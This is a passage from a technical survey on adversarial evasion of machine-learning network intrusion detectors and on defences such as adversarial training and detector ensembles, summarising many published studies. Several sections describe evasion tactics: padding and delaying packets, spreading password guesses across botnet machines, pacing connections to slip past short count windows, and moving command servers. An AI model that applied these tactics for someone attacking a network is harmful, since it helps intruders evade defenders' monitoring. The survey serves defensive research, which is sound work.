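Together, these changes cut Kitsune's average detection rate from 43.6% to 16.6% at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of harmless traffic. Hashemi and colleagues do not report how much of the drop came from the decoys.

The server's rejection message is still informative in this case, because the client can surround it with other replies but cannot easily shorten it or stop the server from sending it. A detector that uses only totals and averages could miss the message among the home page's packets, but one that uses individual packet lengths might still find it.

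### Malware that reports to its own server

Malware often takes instructions from a command server that the attacker runs. In that case, the attacker can pad, split or delay the server's replies as easily as the malware's requests, so server-side byte counts, packet sizes and gaps between packets offer little protection.

The attacker can also change the destination, although the Perturb-ability Score assigns zero to destination addresses and ports. A malware operator can rent a server in another country, direct the malware to it, and use the port normally used for encrypted web traffic. This would change the region and the application that elShehaby and Matrawy derived from the address and port.

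*DeepRed* (Hajizadeh, Golchin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a command-and-control framework for testing learned detectors. The tester trains a substitute model, looks for feature changes that fool it, and then tries to produce those changes through real command traffic.

*Explainable and Transferable Adversarial Attack for ML-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports a laboratory test that included command traffic from two infected machines. The detector caught 92% of the botnet flows before the attack and 12% afterwards, although the attacker knew only half of the features and a tenth of the data. The attack altered feature lists under constraints rather than modifying the packets directly, so the malware might not have been able to produce the same changes.

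elShehaby and Matrawy's padding test also used malware traffic, but it did not test what an operator could achieve by redesigning the server's replies or moving the server.

Statistics about machines that the attacker does not run remain informative. For example, the organisation's name server can record how often a machine looks up addresses that do not exist. A defender can also count how many internal machines contact the same unfamiliar server. Round-trip times are less reliable because the command server can lengthen them by delaying its replies. It cannot reply faster than the distance allows, but the attacker can rent a closer server.

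### Counts that span many connections

A password-guessing program that makes one guess every two seconds opens 30 connections a minute. If everyone else on the network opens 70 in that time, the UNSW-NB15 count of the machine's connections to the login service is about 30 of the last 100. If the attacker splits the guesses across ten infected machines, the count for each machine falls to about 3.

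Another feature counts recent connections to the same destination and service. It stays at 30 or more because every guess still goes to the same server. The attacker can lower this count only by slowing down. At 3 guesses a minute, only about 4 of the last 100 connections would be guesses, but the attack would take ten times as long.

An attacker can exploit a short time window more easily. Some NSL-KDD features cover only the last two seconds, so a program that opens one connection every four seconds never opens two in the same window. The delayed password program runs at this pace and still makes 900 guesses an hour.

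Hashemi and colleagues assumed that the attacker would add no machines or addresses. That assumption is reasonable for a lone attacker but not for someone who already runs a botnet.

Counts grouped by destination are the most useful here, especially the number of rejected logins over hours or days. If an attacker divides 1,000 wrong guesses among ten machines, the destination still records 1,000 rejections. Han and colleagues also note that other people's traffic affects features grouped by destination, which makes it harder for an attacker to set them precisely. Kitsune has no features grouped only by destination. An attacker can still lower the count at each destination by spreading guesses over many servers, and a longer window includes more mistakes by ordinary users.

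### Attackers who do not know the features

Han and colleagues measured how much protection Kitsune gets when the attacker does not know its features, as elShehaby and Matrawy assume. Their least informed attacker knew none of Kitsune's features, so it built a substitute extractor from features that other detectors commonly use and optimised the traffic against those. The table shows the share of malicious packets that Kitsune originally detected but then missed.

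| Traffic | No features known | Half known | Three-quarters known | All known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet | 83% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Fuzzing (sending unexpected inputs to find faults) | 83% | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| Flood using SSDP, a device-discovery protocol | 53% | 69% | 83% | 79% |
| Port scan | 36% | 73% | 77% | 98% |
| Password guessing | 50% | 52% | 60% | 72% |
| Distributed denial of service (DDoS) | 33% | 41% | 50% | 56% |

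Changing the timing of packets or adding new ones affects many features at once, so an attacker who plans around the wrong features can often still evade the detector. Not knowing which features the detector used reduced evasion from 99% to 83% for botnet traffic and from 98% to 36% for port scans. DDoS traffic was difficult to hide even with full knowledge, because its features started much further from those of harmless traffic and the attacker could not close the distance within the limits on extra packets and time.

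Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they altered flow features. An attacker who knew 20% of the features evaded five models between 47% and 78% of the time. Knowing 40% of the features raised the range to between 57% and nearly 100%.

Han and colleagues also checked whether the altered attacks still worked. Their study is therefore an exception to the criticism in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* that researchers had not done so. They replayed the original and altered traffic on test networks and compared the results. In the botnet case, for example, they checked whether the malware's scan still found eight vulnerable devices. The altered attacks had the same effect as the originals in all six cases, although the denial-of-service floods lost some bandwidth.

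These attackers still needed some knowledge of the network. Han and colleagues' method learns from examples of harmless traffic, and *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) notes that such attacks need training data that represents the victim's environment. The tests also used Kitsune with all its features. Knowing a detector's features would not help an attacker who could not move any of them, so secrecy matters only for features the attacker can move. In these tests, it often gave limited protection.

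### What network rules leave the attacker

In *Adversarial Examples for Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Sheatsley, Papernot and colleagues expected the rules of network traffic to make evasion harder. They tested this partly on NSL-KDD, whose 41 features become 123 model inputs when each category, such as a type of service, gets its own yes-or-no input. They inferred from the training data which inputs can occur with each protocol. TCP flows could use 112 inputs, UDP flows 27, and ICMP flows 29. The rules therefore restricted UDP and ICMP heavily but left most inputs available to TCP, which accounts for most of the dataset.

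The attack repeatedly changes the most influential feature that the rules allow it to change, until the model classifies the flow as harmless. Against one NSL-KDD model, it changed about four inputs per flow on average. It disguised at least 99% of denial-of-service attacks, probes and attempts to gain remote access, but only 4% of attempts by ordinary users to gain administrator rights.

Sheatsley and colleagues then let the attacker change only a random set of features and held the rest fixed. For each of 55,723 such sets, they tried to disguise 317 attacks that the model had classified with the most confidence, producing about 17.7 million altered samples. The success rate began to decline when the attacker could change only about 12 features, and it was just under 50% with five.

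This result shows that a model can depend heavily on a few features, but not that an attacker could change them. A random set of five might include the service, the protocol or a statistic about other machines. The 50% is also an average over many sets, so some sets may give the attacker far less.

Following the protocol rules does not guarantee that the original attack still works. In one of Sheatsley and colleagues' examples, the algorithm changes a UDP flow's service from TFTP, a simple file-transfer protocol, to FTP. Because FTP uses TCP, the algorithm also changes the protocol to TCP and zeroes the features that do not apply to TCP. The new feature values may describe a valid flow, but an attack that depends on TFTP cannot work over FTP.

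elShehaby and Matrawy make a broader version of this objection: Sheatsley and colleagues altered feature lists, while real packets face many more restrictions and unintended changes. Sheatsley and colleagues accept that it would be intractable to build matching traffic by hand. They suggest that attackers could use a commercial traffic generator, such as the one that produced the attacks in UNSW-NB15, but they did not test this.

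Sheatsley and colleagues also conclude that reducing the number of features may be ineffective, which seems to contradict McCarthy and colleagues' results. But McCarthy and colleagues limited the size of each change, whereas Sheatsley and colleagues limited how many features could change and put much less emphasis on size.

Protecting some features may also help little if the model still uses others that an attacker can change. In *CPAD*, Koungni, Siracusa and Doriguzzi-Corin (2025) evaded a deep-learning model on four types of attack without altering the features they considered unchangeable. Hashemi and colleagues likewise kept features of the victim's packets fixed when attacking two flow-based detectors. Average detection fell from 60.8% to 35.2% for one and from 49.3% to 35.7% for the other, although some of the altered feature lists may not correspond to any real packets.

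### Features that identify the test network

A feature can be hard to change and still be a poor sign of an attack. Nearly all of Sheatsley and colleagues' altered samples set the service to IRC, a chat protocol, and raised a count of operations on access-control files. In NSL-KDD, flows with these values were overwhelmingly harmless, so the model had learned to classify them as safe. Relying on this dataset shortcut would be dangerous on a real network, because botnets have long used IRC to carry commands. Yet the Perturb-ability Score would put the service in its low-perturbability class.

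Time-to-live, a number in each packet's header, could create a similar shortcut. It falls by one at every router, and operating systems commonly start it at 64, 128 or 255. The value a sensor records therefore depends on the sender's operating system and the number of routers the packet has crossed. If every attack in a dataset comes from one machine, a model can recognise that machine by its time-to-live.

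An attacker can choose the starting time-to-live (TTL) of its own packets, so the client's TTL may be neither protected nor informative. The server's TTL is harder to change, but it mostly describes the server. If researchers aimed their attacks at one group of servers and recorded harmless traffic from another, the server's TTL could perfectly separate the attacks from the harmless traffic.

The destination's region carries the same risk if all the victims are in one place. The risk is greater when researchers also use addresses to assign labels. CIC-IDS2017 had labels for flows but not for packets, so Hashemi and colleagues labelled every packet sent between the attackers' and victims' addresses during an attack as malicious. A model with access to addresses and times could reproduce those labels without learning anything about how the attacks behaved.

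### Why similar F1 scores are weak evidence

elShehaby and Matrawy's linear SVM gave almost suspiciously stable results on UNSW-NB15. Its precision was 91.29% and its detection rate 99.97% when it used all the features. Both figures were exactly the same with only low-class features, and again with the low and medium classes together. The other three models also had nearly the same F1 scores as before.

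One explanation is that the low-class features describe attacks well. Another is that one or two of them identify the machines in the test network. Any of the models could learn a simple rule from those one or two features, and removing the other features would make little difference. The F1 scores cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Zhang and colleagues found that models can be highly accurate without features that resist attack. They trained models using only "non-robust" features, which they define as both important to the model's decisions and sensitive to small changes. The number of features made little difference to accuracy.

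Zhang and colleagues, for example, divided the range of total time between client packets into 14 equal intervals. All the malicious flows fell into one interval, while harmless flows appeared in all 14. A model can achieve high accuracy by learning which interval contains the malicious flows, but an attacker only has to move a flow into the next interval to make it look harmless.

The features labelled "robust" are not necessarily hard to change. For botnet traffic, they include mean packet length, which an attacker can easily raise with padding. The label describes how the model responds to changes in a feature, not how easily an attacker can make those changes.

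Errors in the datasets make F1 scores even harder to interpret, because a model gets credit for agreeing with a wrong label. The original CSE-CIC-IDS2018, for example, had problems with its labels and with how its features were generated.

Correcting a dataset can change a detector's F1 considerably without making the detector any safer. In Vitorino and colleagues' experiments, switching to the corrected CIC-IDS2017 raised the timing models' F1 by about ten percentage points, but the models remained practically useless under attack. The increase was much larger than any change elShehaby and Matrawy saw after feature selection.

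elShehaby and Matrawy held back 20% of each dataset for testing, so the test flows came from the same networks as the training flows. A shortcut that worked in training would therefore probably work in testing too. A better check would be to train the detector on one network and test it on another, with different machines, addresses and distances between them.

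## Adversarial training on traffic an attacker could send

Some features that an attacker can change also provide much of the evidence of an attack, so a defender may not want to remove them. Adversarial training keeps these features and trains the model on altered attacks. For the password guess, the defender would add padded and delayed guesses to the training data, still labelled as attacks. The model should then rely less on a guess having 1,000 client bytes or lasting 2 seconds.

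### The objective

Ordinary training looks for the model settings that give the smallest average error on the training data. Adversarial training looks for the settings that give the smallest average error after each example has undergone the most damaging change that the defender allows:

min_θ E_(*x*,*y*)∼*D* [ max_δ∈*S* *L*(*f*_θ(*x* + δ), *y*) ]

Here *x* is a feature list from the training data *D*, and *y* is its correct label. The model *f* has parameters θ, which training adjusts. The loss *L* is a penalty that grows as the model's score moves away from the correct label. The change to the feature list is δ, and *S* is the set of changes the defender allows. The inner maximum is the highest loss that any allowed change can cause for an example. *E* averages these losses over the data, and the outer minimum means that training adjusts θ to make this average as small as possible.

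A common loss for an attack flow with score *p* is −ln *p*. Suppose the password guess scores 0.91 unaltered, 0.70 with padding, 0.60 with delay and 0.30 with both. The losses are 0.09, 0.36, 0.51 and 1.20, so the inner maximum is 1.20, from the version with both padding and delay. If training raises that version's score above the alert threshold of 0.80 and it remains the lowest of the four, all four versions will set off an alert.

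### The training loop

For a neural network, training usually goes as follows:

1. The software takes a batch of labelled flows.
2. For each flow, it searches the allowed set for a change that raises the current model's loss.
3. It gives the altered flow the same label as the original.
4. It adjusts θ to reduce the loss on the altered flows, often together with the originals.
5. It takes the next batch and searches again, because changes that fooled the old model may not fool the updated one.

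A common search method for the second step is projected gradient descent (PGD):

*x*_(*t*+1) = Π( *x*_*t* + α · sign(∇*L*) )

The gradient ∇*L* gives the direction to move each feature to raise the loss. At each step, PGD moves every feature by a small amount α in that direction, and Π brings any feature that has passed the allowed limit back within it. FGSM, which McCarthy and colleagues used in their feature-removal experiment, takes a single step. Neither method is certain to find the change that raises the loss most, so a model may resist the method used in training and still be vulnerable to a better one.

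*On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023) describes two versions of the loop that need less computation than the full one, which takes about 8 to 10 times as much as ordinary training. In adversarial retraining, the defender generates altered examples once, adds them to the data and trains the model again. This also works for models without gradients, such as decision trees. In adversarial fine-tuning, the defender trains the model normally at first and uses altered examples only in later rounds. Several of the network studies below use retraining, so their altered examples are not updated as the model changes.

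### A small ball or real packets

Image researchers usually define *S* as a small ball around the original, in which each feature may rise or fall by at most ε. Many intrusion detection studies have borrowed this definition and apply it to standardised features, where one unit equals one standard deviation. The table below applies an ε of 0.3 to the password guess, using invented standard deviations.

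| Feature | Original | Standard deviation | Range inside the ball | With padding and delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client bytes | 1,000 | 2,000 | 400–1,600 | 2,000 |
| Server bytes | 3,000 | 5,000 | 1,500–4,500 | 3,000 |
| Duration | 2 s | 4 s | 0.8–3.2 s | 4 s |
| Bytes per second | 2,000 | 3,000 | 1,100–2,900 | 1,250 |

The padded and delayed guess lies outside the ball, so training might never include anything like it. The ball also contains flows that padding and delay cannot produce, such as one with the server's reply shrunk to 1,500 bytes. Raising ε to 0.5 would be just enough to bring the real attack inside, but the ball would then also contain a guess with no client bytes and no duration. A larger ball is also more likely to overlap with harmless traffic, and the model has to treat everything in the ball as an attack.

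The defender can avoid this by changing the packets and extracting the features again. In the notation for traffic space, the objective becomes:

min_θ E_(*z*,*y*)∼*D* [ max_*T*∈*A* *L*(*f*_θ(φ(*T*(*z*))), *y*) ]

The set *A* now contains changes to traffic, such as padding and delays, that leave the attack working. When the traffic changes, the byte rate and other dependent features change automatically. Gradients generally cannot pass through the feature extraction step φ, so finding a damaging change *T* requires a slower search. If the defender leaves a tactic out of *A*, the model is not trained against it.

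Nasir, Javed and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection*, assume an attacker who knows the model and can change any standardised UNSW-NB15 feature by up to 0.3. They argue that this limit keeps the traffic meaningful, but the password example shows why it may not.

LARAR measures how much an altered input changes the output of each hidden layer in a neural network. It adds these changes to the loss as penalties, and the network learns a separate weight for each layer's penalty. PGD attacks succeeded 91.1% of the time against an ordinary network, 71.3% against one trained with an earlier form of adversarial training, and 66.8% against one trained with LARAR. The LARAR network's accuracy on unaltered traffic was 95.0%, slightly higher than that of the other two.

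A defense that lets an attacker succeed two-thirds of the time offers little protection, and the true success rate may be higher. Nasir and colleagues ran PGD for ten steps of 0.01, so it could move a feature by only 0.1 from its random starting point, although the limit was 0.3. FGSM, normally the weaker attack, succeeded slightly more often against LARAR, at 68.6%. The reported success rates are also 100% minus accuracy, so they include the model's ordinary mistakes.

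The layer weights do not seem to work as intended either. Training adjusts them to reduce the total loss, so it can keep lowering them, and they fell from 1 to about −19. A negative weight turns the penalty into a reward for making the layer less stable. The layers still became more stable, but some of that could be due to another part of the loss, which directly penalises changes in the last hidden layer. The small improvement over earlier adversarial training may therefore have little to do with the layer weights.

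### Training on obfuscated attacks

In *Improving Network Intrusion Detection Classifiers by Non-payload-Based Exploit-Independent Obfuscations*, Homoliak, Teknös and colleagues (2018) altered real connections. They attacked six vulnerable services in a virtual network while a tool delayed, dropped, damaged, duplicated, reordered or fragmented the packets. They used 17 settings, including a constant eight-second delay and the loss of a quarter of the packets, and filtered out combinations that made an attack fail. The final dataset contained 10,805 legitimate connections, 162 ordinary attacks and 478 obfuscated ones.

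Models trained without obfuscated attacks often missed them. A support vector machine detected 82.7% of ordinary attacks but 26.3% of all attacks when obfuscated ones were counted too. A decision tree's detection rate fell from 95.7% to 52.0%.

Homoliak and colleagues then added obfuscated attacks to the training data. They tried this first with the original features and then with a new set selected using the obfuscated attacks as well.

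| Model | Detection, original features | Detection, new features | False positives before | False positives after, new features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 80.3% | 99.5% | 0.01% | 0.13% |
| Decision tree | 67.3% | 98.4% | 0.09% | 0.19% |
| Naive Bayes with kernels | 93.3% | 98.8% | 0.02% | 0.99% |
| Logistic regression | 74.7% | 97.5% | 0.20% | 1.68% |
| Naive Bayes | 60.3% | 98.6% | 8.14% | 3.75% |

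They report that detection rose by 4.2 to 73.3 percentage points with the new features. The false-positive rate rose by 0.1 to 1.48 points for four models and fell by 4.4 points for the simpler version of naive Bayes, which had raised many false alarms to begin with. Even a rise of about one point can mean many more false alarms. The rate for the kernel version of naive Bayes went from 0.02% to 0.99%, about 50 times as high.

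These gains come from both adversarial training and the new features. After retraining, the decision tree detected 67.3% of attacks with its original features and 98.4% with the new ones. For the support vector machine, retraining without the new features accounted for 54.1 of the 73.3 points gained.

Homoliak and colleagues also disturbed some of the legitimate traffic, because a model might otherwise learn that lost or late packets are signs of an attack and flag anyone with a poor connection. Only 109 of these legitimate connections came from simulated normal use. Another 2,252 came from password guessing, which they labelled as legitimate because a single failed login looks much the same whoever makes it. So their models were not trained to detect the password guess in this section's example.

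In the table, the training and test data contain different connections but the same kinds of obfuscation. Homoliak and colleagues also ran a harder test, leaving one setting out of the training data and then testing the models on it. Average detection across the five models was above 93% for 16 of the 17 settings. For the other, fragmentation into packets of at most 250 bytes, it was 65.2%, and the decision tree caught fewer than half of these attacks.

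They then left out all four fragmentation settings at once, and detection of fragmented attacks averaged 81.3%, down from about 88% when they left out one setting at a time. They attribute this to the features, most of which are sensitive to packet length. For every other type of obfuscation, average detection stayed above 97%, even when the models had never seen that type.

This is encouraging, but the obfuscations were not entirely new to the system, because Homoliak and colleagues had selected the features using the whole dataset, including the attacks they later held out. They also chose the 17 settings in advance instead of searching for the ones most likely to fool each model, so an attacker who did search might have more success.

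### Generating altered flows within constraints

Running real exploits is slow, and 478 obfuscated connections are few for training a model. In *Adaptative Perturbation Patterns*, Vitorino, Oliveira and Praça (2022) instead generate altered feature lists, using constraints they learn separately for each type of attack.

Their method, A2PM, changes a numerical feature by 10% to 30% of its usual range. If one type of attack lasts 1 to 11 seconds, for example, A2PM changes the duration by 1 to 3 seconds and keeps the result between 1 and 11 seconds. For categorical features such as connection flags, it picks a combination that already occurs in the data for that type of attack. It does not change the port or protocol.

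Vitorino and colleagues added one altered flow for each malicious flow in the training data, then attacked the models for up to 50 rounds. On CIC-IDS2017, a single round reduced the accuracy of an ordinary random forest on malicious flows by about 33 percentage points. With adversarial training, the forest kept its original accuracy of 99.91% throughout the attack.

The benefit was smaller on IoT-23, a dataset of malware on connected devices. Under attack, a random forest's accuracy settled at about 86% without adversarial training and stayed above 99% with it. A neural network still missed many altered flows after the same training. Adversarial training also did little to stop the models from confusing one type of attack with another, although that matters less if the operator still gets an alert.

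A2PM keeps each number within a plausible range, but the numbers may be inconsistent with each other. Vitorino and colleagues give an altered Slowloris flow as an example of realism. The original flow lasted 109 seconds, and its packet rate and mean gap between packets both imply nine packets. The altered flow lasts 119 seconds. Its packet rate implies about five packets but its mean gap implies about seven, so no real flow could have both values.

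*Robustifying ML-powered Network Classifiers with PANTS* (Jin and Apostolaki, 2024) enforces this arithmetic with a constraint solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy a set of equations and limits. The paper's tool, PANTS, first uses PGD or a similar method to generate feature values that would fool a classifier. It then uses the solver to look for packets that match the most important of these values.

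Suppose a flow has three packets, which arrive after gaps of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 seconds. The client sends the first and third, and can delay them by at most 20% of the flow's duration, or 0.2 seconds in total. PGD generates target values of 0.9 seconds for the longest gap, 0.4 seconds for the mean gap, and a larger mean packet size. The solver cannot produce a 0.9-second gap, which would need 0.3 seconds of delay, so PANTS drops that value. The solver can reach the mean gap by adding the full 0.2 seconds of delay, and the mean packet size by adding padding. PANTS then extracts the features again and checks whether the classifier still misclassifies the flow.

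Jin and Apostolaki report that repeated training on these flows improved robustness by 52.7% without reducing accuracy, and that the improvement extended to attackers with abilities not covered in training. Training on extra synthetic traffic not designed to fool the model provided 92% to 99% less improvement for three types of model and no improvement for a fourth, so the gains from PANTS did not come simply from having more data.

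None of the three classifiers in these tests appears to be an intrusion detector. The labels in the result files, "app", "vpn" and "vca", probably refer to applications, VPN traffic and video calls. Jin and Apostolaki's main example is a network operator who identifies online games to give them a faster route. The same technique could work for intrusion detection, but the defender would need constraints that keep each attack working, and the 52.7% figure may not apply.

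### Whether cheap examples are enough

If unrealistic examples protected a model as well as realistic ones, defenders could use PGD without having to write constraints. Dyrmishi and colleagues tested this on recorded traffic from three botnets, Neris, Rbot and Virut. They trained neural networks on examples from PGD or from FENCE, an attack that changes an influential feature and recalculates the features that depend on it. They then attacked every network with FENCE. All of the FENCE examples and none of the PGD examples satisfied the constraints the researchers checked.

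| Botnet | Training | AUROC on unaltered traffic | Altered botnet flows detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neris | Ordinary | 0.975 | 0% |
| Neris | PGD | 0.973 | 100% |
| Neris | FENCE | 0.966 | 100% |
| Rbot | Ordinary | 0.635 | 84.9% |
| Rbot | PGD | 0.635 | 100% |
| Rbot | FENCE | 0.596 | 100% |
| Virut | Ordinary | 0.800 | 70.8% |
| Virut | PGD | 0.788 | 100% |
| Virut | FENCE | 0.719 | 100% |

The unrealistic examples worked as well as the realistic ones. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that PGD and FENCE moved the flows in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity between 0.88 and 0.97, where 1 means identical directions. In the Neris data, both attacks also made their largest change to the number of bytes sent from port 443. PGD changed many other features, some in impossible ways, but training on its examples still exposed the network to changes in the feature that mattered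 most.

The same approach worked less well elsewhere. Dyrmishi and colleagues trained a film-review classifier on misspelled words, then attacked it by replacing words with synonyms. Training on misspellings raised accuracy under attack from 5.5% to 9.3%, while training on synonyms raised it to 17.7%. Generating four times as many misspellings did not make them as effective as synonyms. The two kinds of change had a cosine similarity of 0.89, about the same as for Neris, but the misspelled reviews covered a much smaller part of the model's feature space. For malware files, the PGD examples moved in different directions from the realistic ones, made much smaller changes and gave little or no protection.

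Examples that are easy to generate may therefore be enough if they exploit the same weakness as the real attack and cover enough of the ways to exploit it. A defender cannot easily check this without generating some realistic examples for comparison, so some of the extra work remains.

The 100% results also warrant caution. FENCE changes feature lists, and Dyrmishi and colleagues sent no traffic in their experiment, although they argue that traffic matching the changed features always exists. The detection figures also cover only altered botnet flows, so a model that flagged everything would score 100%. The Rbot detectors had an AUROC of about 0.6, where guessing gives 0.5, so they would be of little use on a real network even if they caught every altered flow.

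In *Detection of Adversarial Examples by Adversarial Training*, Catillo, Pecchia and Villano (2025) applied FGSM and a traffic-space attack to normal and denial-of-service traffic from a controlled test network. They conclude that feature-space examples are a questionable basis for training intrusion detectors, especially if the attacker alters traffic before the detector extracts the features.

The type of attack may explain much of the difference. FENCE and PGD both follow the network's gradients, so they can easily end up exploiting the same feature. Delaying or splitting packets changes whichever features depend on them, in combinations that FGSM may never produce. For a defender concerned mainly with real traffic, Catillo and colleagues' results are more relevant than a perfect score against FENCE.

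### Why the results conflict

Han and colleagues found that adversarial training gave Kitsune "very limited and unstable" protection against their traffic-space attack, while a random forest in another test kept 99.91% accuracy. The two tests used different training data, which may explain the difference in results.

Vitorino and colleagues used A2PM to generate both the training examples and the test attacks. They ran A2PM against the retrained model, so the attacks could adapt to it, but only by making the kinds of change that the model had been trained on.

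Han and colleagues retrained their models on 80% of the adversarial feature lists from the first stage of their attack and used the other 20% for testing. These lists are targets that the altered packets rarely match exactly, so a model could learn to recognise the lists and still miss the packets. Han and colleagues explain that retraining makes such targets harder to find, but the attacker can still exploit vulnerable features while changing the traffic unless the defender removes those features.

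Kitsune's design may have added to the problem. It learns what harmless traffic looks like and flags anything unusual, so it does not normally train on labelled attacks, but the objective at the start of this section assumes that every example has a label.

*Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026) reports another large gain under favourable conditions. Adversarial training of several models together reduced average attack success from 41% to 3%. All eight attacks tested altered feature lists using one substitute neural network. The trained system treats adversarial samples as a separate class and tries to identify the attack that produced each one, so it was probably trained on the same attacks. An attacker who targeted the trained system directly might do considerably better.

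Training on mild changes to traffic may also protect a detector against severe ones. *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks* (2026) provides some evidence of this for a detector that analyses a graph of which machines communicate with each other. An attacker can disguise an infected machine by having it open harmless connections to random targets. Detectors trained on a few such connections also did better than ordinary ones when the attacker added many more.

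But Homoliak and colleagues' models, which had trained on packets limited to 500, 750 and 1,000 bytes, still missed about a third of the attacks when the limit was 250 bytes. Testing a detector only at the strengths used in training could therefore be misleading, even if the type of attack is the same.

elShehaby and Matrawy present this dependence on particular attacks as a reason to prefer removing or masking features, which does not require the defender to predict how the attacker will search for a change.

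### Generation time and lost performance

Realistic examples can take much longer to generate. The table shows average times from two studies. Dyrmishi and colleagues ran the botnet and malware attacks, and Vitorino and colleagues ran A2PM on different hardware.

| Method | What it alters | Time per example |
|---|---|---|
| A2PM | Network features, within learned ranges | 0.0002 s |
| PGD | Botnet features, without constraints | 0.12 s |
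| FENCE | Botnet features, with constraints | 0.95 s |
| PGD | Malware features, without constraints | 0.002 s |
| AIMED | Working malware files | 45.3 s |

The CIC-IDS2017 training data that Vitorino and colleagues used contains about 186,000 malicious flows. At these rates, altering each flow once would take about half a minute with A2PM, 6 hours with PGD and 49 hours with FENCE. The full training loop generates new examples in every round, so ten rounds with FENCE would take about 20 days on one machine. Defenders could shorten this by running many searches in parallel or altering only a sample of the flows.

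Constraints also take time to write. Dyrmishi and colleagues note that a domain expert usually has to specify them, and that researchers need an isolated machine to run realistic attacks on malware detectors because the files could damage their own systems.

Studies disagree about whether training on unrealistic examples harms performance on unaltered traffic more than training on realistic ones. Jin and Apostolaki found that ordinary PGD training reduced accuracy without making their classifiers much more robust. But in the botnet experiments, the realistic examples did more harm: training with FENCE lowered AUROC by 0.009 to 0.080, while PGD lowered it by at most 0.012.

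The size of the changes may explain this. Dyrmishi and colleagues stopped PGD as soon as an example fooled the model, which kept the changes small. For Neris, FENCE moved flows about four times as far on average. Examples that move further towards harmless traffic are harder to separate from it, even if all are realistic. Jin and Apostolaki's version of PGD training did not stop early in this way, and it replaced the original flows instead of adding to them.

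Homoliak and colleagues recommend retraining whenever a new form of obfuscation becomes known. They favour naive Bayes because it models attacks and legitimate traffic separately, so the defender can update the attack part alone, whereas support vector machines, decision trees and logistic regression need retraining on all the data. In their experiments, the kernel version of naive Bayes also performed best when they retrained it without changing its features, detecting 93.3% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 0.73%.

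## Combining detectors that look at different features

Adversarial training still produces a single model, so an attacker who finds a change that fools it evades the whole system. Defenders can instead run several detectors on the same traffic and combine their outputs. This helps only if a change that fools one detector often fails to fool the others.

### How voting changes the odds

Suppose an attacker alters password guesses and evades each of three detectors 30% of the time, and each detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless flows. Under majority voting, the system raises an alert when at least two detectors flag a flow, while an alert-on-any rule requires only one.

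If the detectors fail independently, the attacker beats the majority vote by fooling exactly two of them or all three:

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216

To evade an alert-on-any rule, the attacker must fool all three detectors, which happens 2.7% of the time (0.3³). By the same reasoning, two or more detectors wrongly flag the same harmless flow about 0.03% of the time, and at least one does so about 3% of the time (1 − 0.99³).

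| Rule | Evasion, independent failures | Evasion, same samples fool all three | False positives, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 30% | 30% | 1% |
| Majority voting | 21.6% | 30% | 0.03% |
| Alert-on-any | 2.7% | 30% | 3% |

If the same samples evade all three detectors, voting doesn't reduce evasion. Alert-on-any could then produce up to three times as many false alarms as a single detector while missing just as many attacks. Majority voting can even increase evasion. For example, if each detector misses 30% of the samples and every sample that evades detection fools exactly two detectors, the vote misses 45%.

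Alert-on-any also catches more attacks partly because it raises more alerts. A single detector would catch more attacks too if the operator lowered its threshold until it flagged 3% of harmless traffic. For a fair comparison, the defender could set each of the three detectors to flag about 0.33% of harmless traffic, which keeps the total near 1%, but each would then miss more attacks.

### When one change undoes another

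Defenders can make the detectors differ in several ways. They can train different models, such as a decision tree and a neural network, on the same features. They can train the same type of model on different features, such as packet sizes for one and the gaps between packets for another. Or they can use different views of the traffic, such as packet timing, flow totals, payload and behaviour across hosts.

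Combining models that use the same features doesn't force an attacker to meet conflicting demands. If padding and delay give a password guess the same flow record as a harmless login, the guess will fool any model that uses only that record. A less perfect disguise may fool only some of the models, but the attacker can keep adjusting the same few numbers until it fools them all.

Combining detectors that look at different features may give the attacker more work without forcing a trade-off. For example, the attacker can pad packets to fool a detector that looks at size and wait longer to fool one that looks at timing. The attacker faces a trade-off only when a change that fools one detector makes the traffic look more suspicious to another.

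The original password guess has 20 packets and 4,000 bytes, and lasts 2 seconds. Suppose one detector flags login flows shorter than 4 seconds, another flags rates below 2,000 bytes per second, and a third flags mean packet sizes above 300 bytes. Stretching the guess to 4 seconds passes the first detector but halves the rate to 1,000 bytes per second. Adding 4,000 bytes of padding restores the rate but raises the mean packet size to 400 bytes. To pass the third detector as well, the attacker must spread the 8,000 bytes over at least 27 packets. If a fourth detector flags flows with more than 25 packets, no version of the guess can pass all four.

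A single model that uses all these features could learn the same limits, but in many such models one feature can offset another, so a very ordinary packet size might make up for a suspicious byte rate. Raising an alert when any detector fires prevents this, because the attacker has to evade every detector. Majority voting lets the attacker ignore one of three detectors, and averaging the detectors' scores lets features offset each other again.

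Changing behaviour across hosts to evade detection can interfere with the attack. For example, an attacker who is guessing passwords can lower a destination's count of rejected logins only by guessing more slowly or spreading the guesses over more targets.

Payload inspection may create less of a conflict for the attacker. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their attack, which changes packet timing and adds packets, does not work against systems that also inspect payloads. They suggest combining it with polymorphic blending, an older technique, to encrypt the malicious payload. Encryption and timing changes affect mostly different measurements, so an attacker may be able to do both, but Han and colleagues did not test the combination.

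Defenders can also treat disagreement between detectors as a possible sign of an attack. *AMDS* (Olukola and Rahimi, 2026) uses it as one of several signals.

### Voting among three models in TIKI-TAKA

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems and Defense Mechanisms*, Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras present TIKI-TAKA, a framework for attacking and defending learned detectors. They trained three neural networks on CSE-CIC-IDS2018: a fully connected network (MLP), a convolutional network (CNN), and a convolutional network with added layers for sequences (C-LSTM). All three used the same 65 features and had F1 scores of about 0.96.

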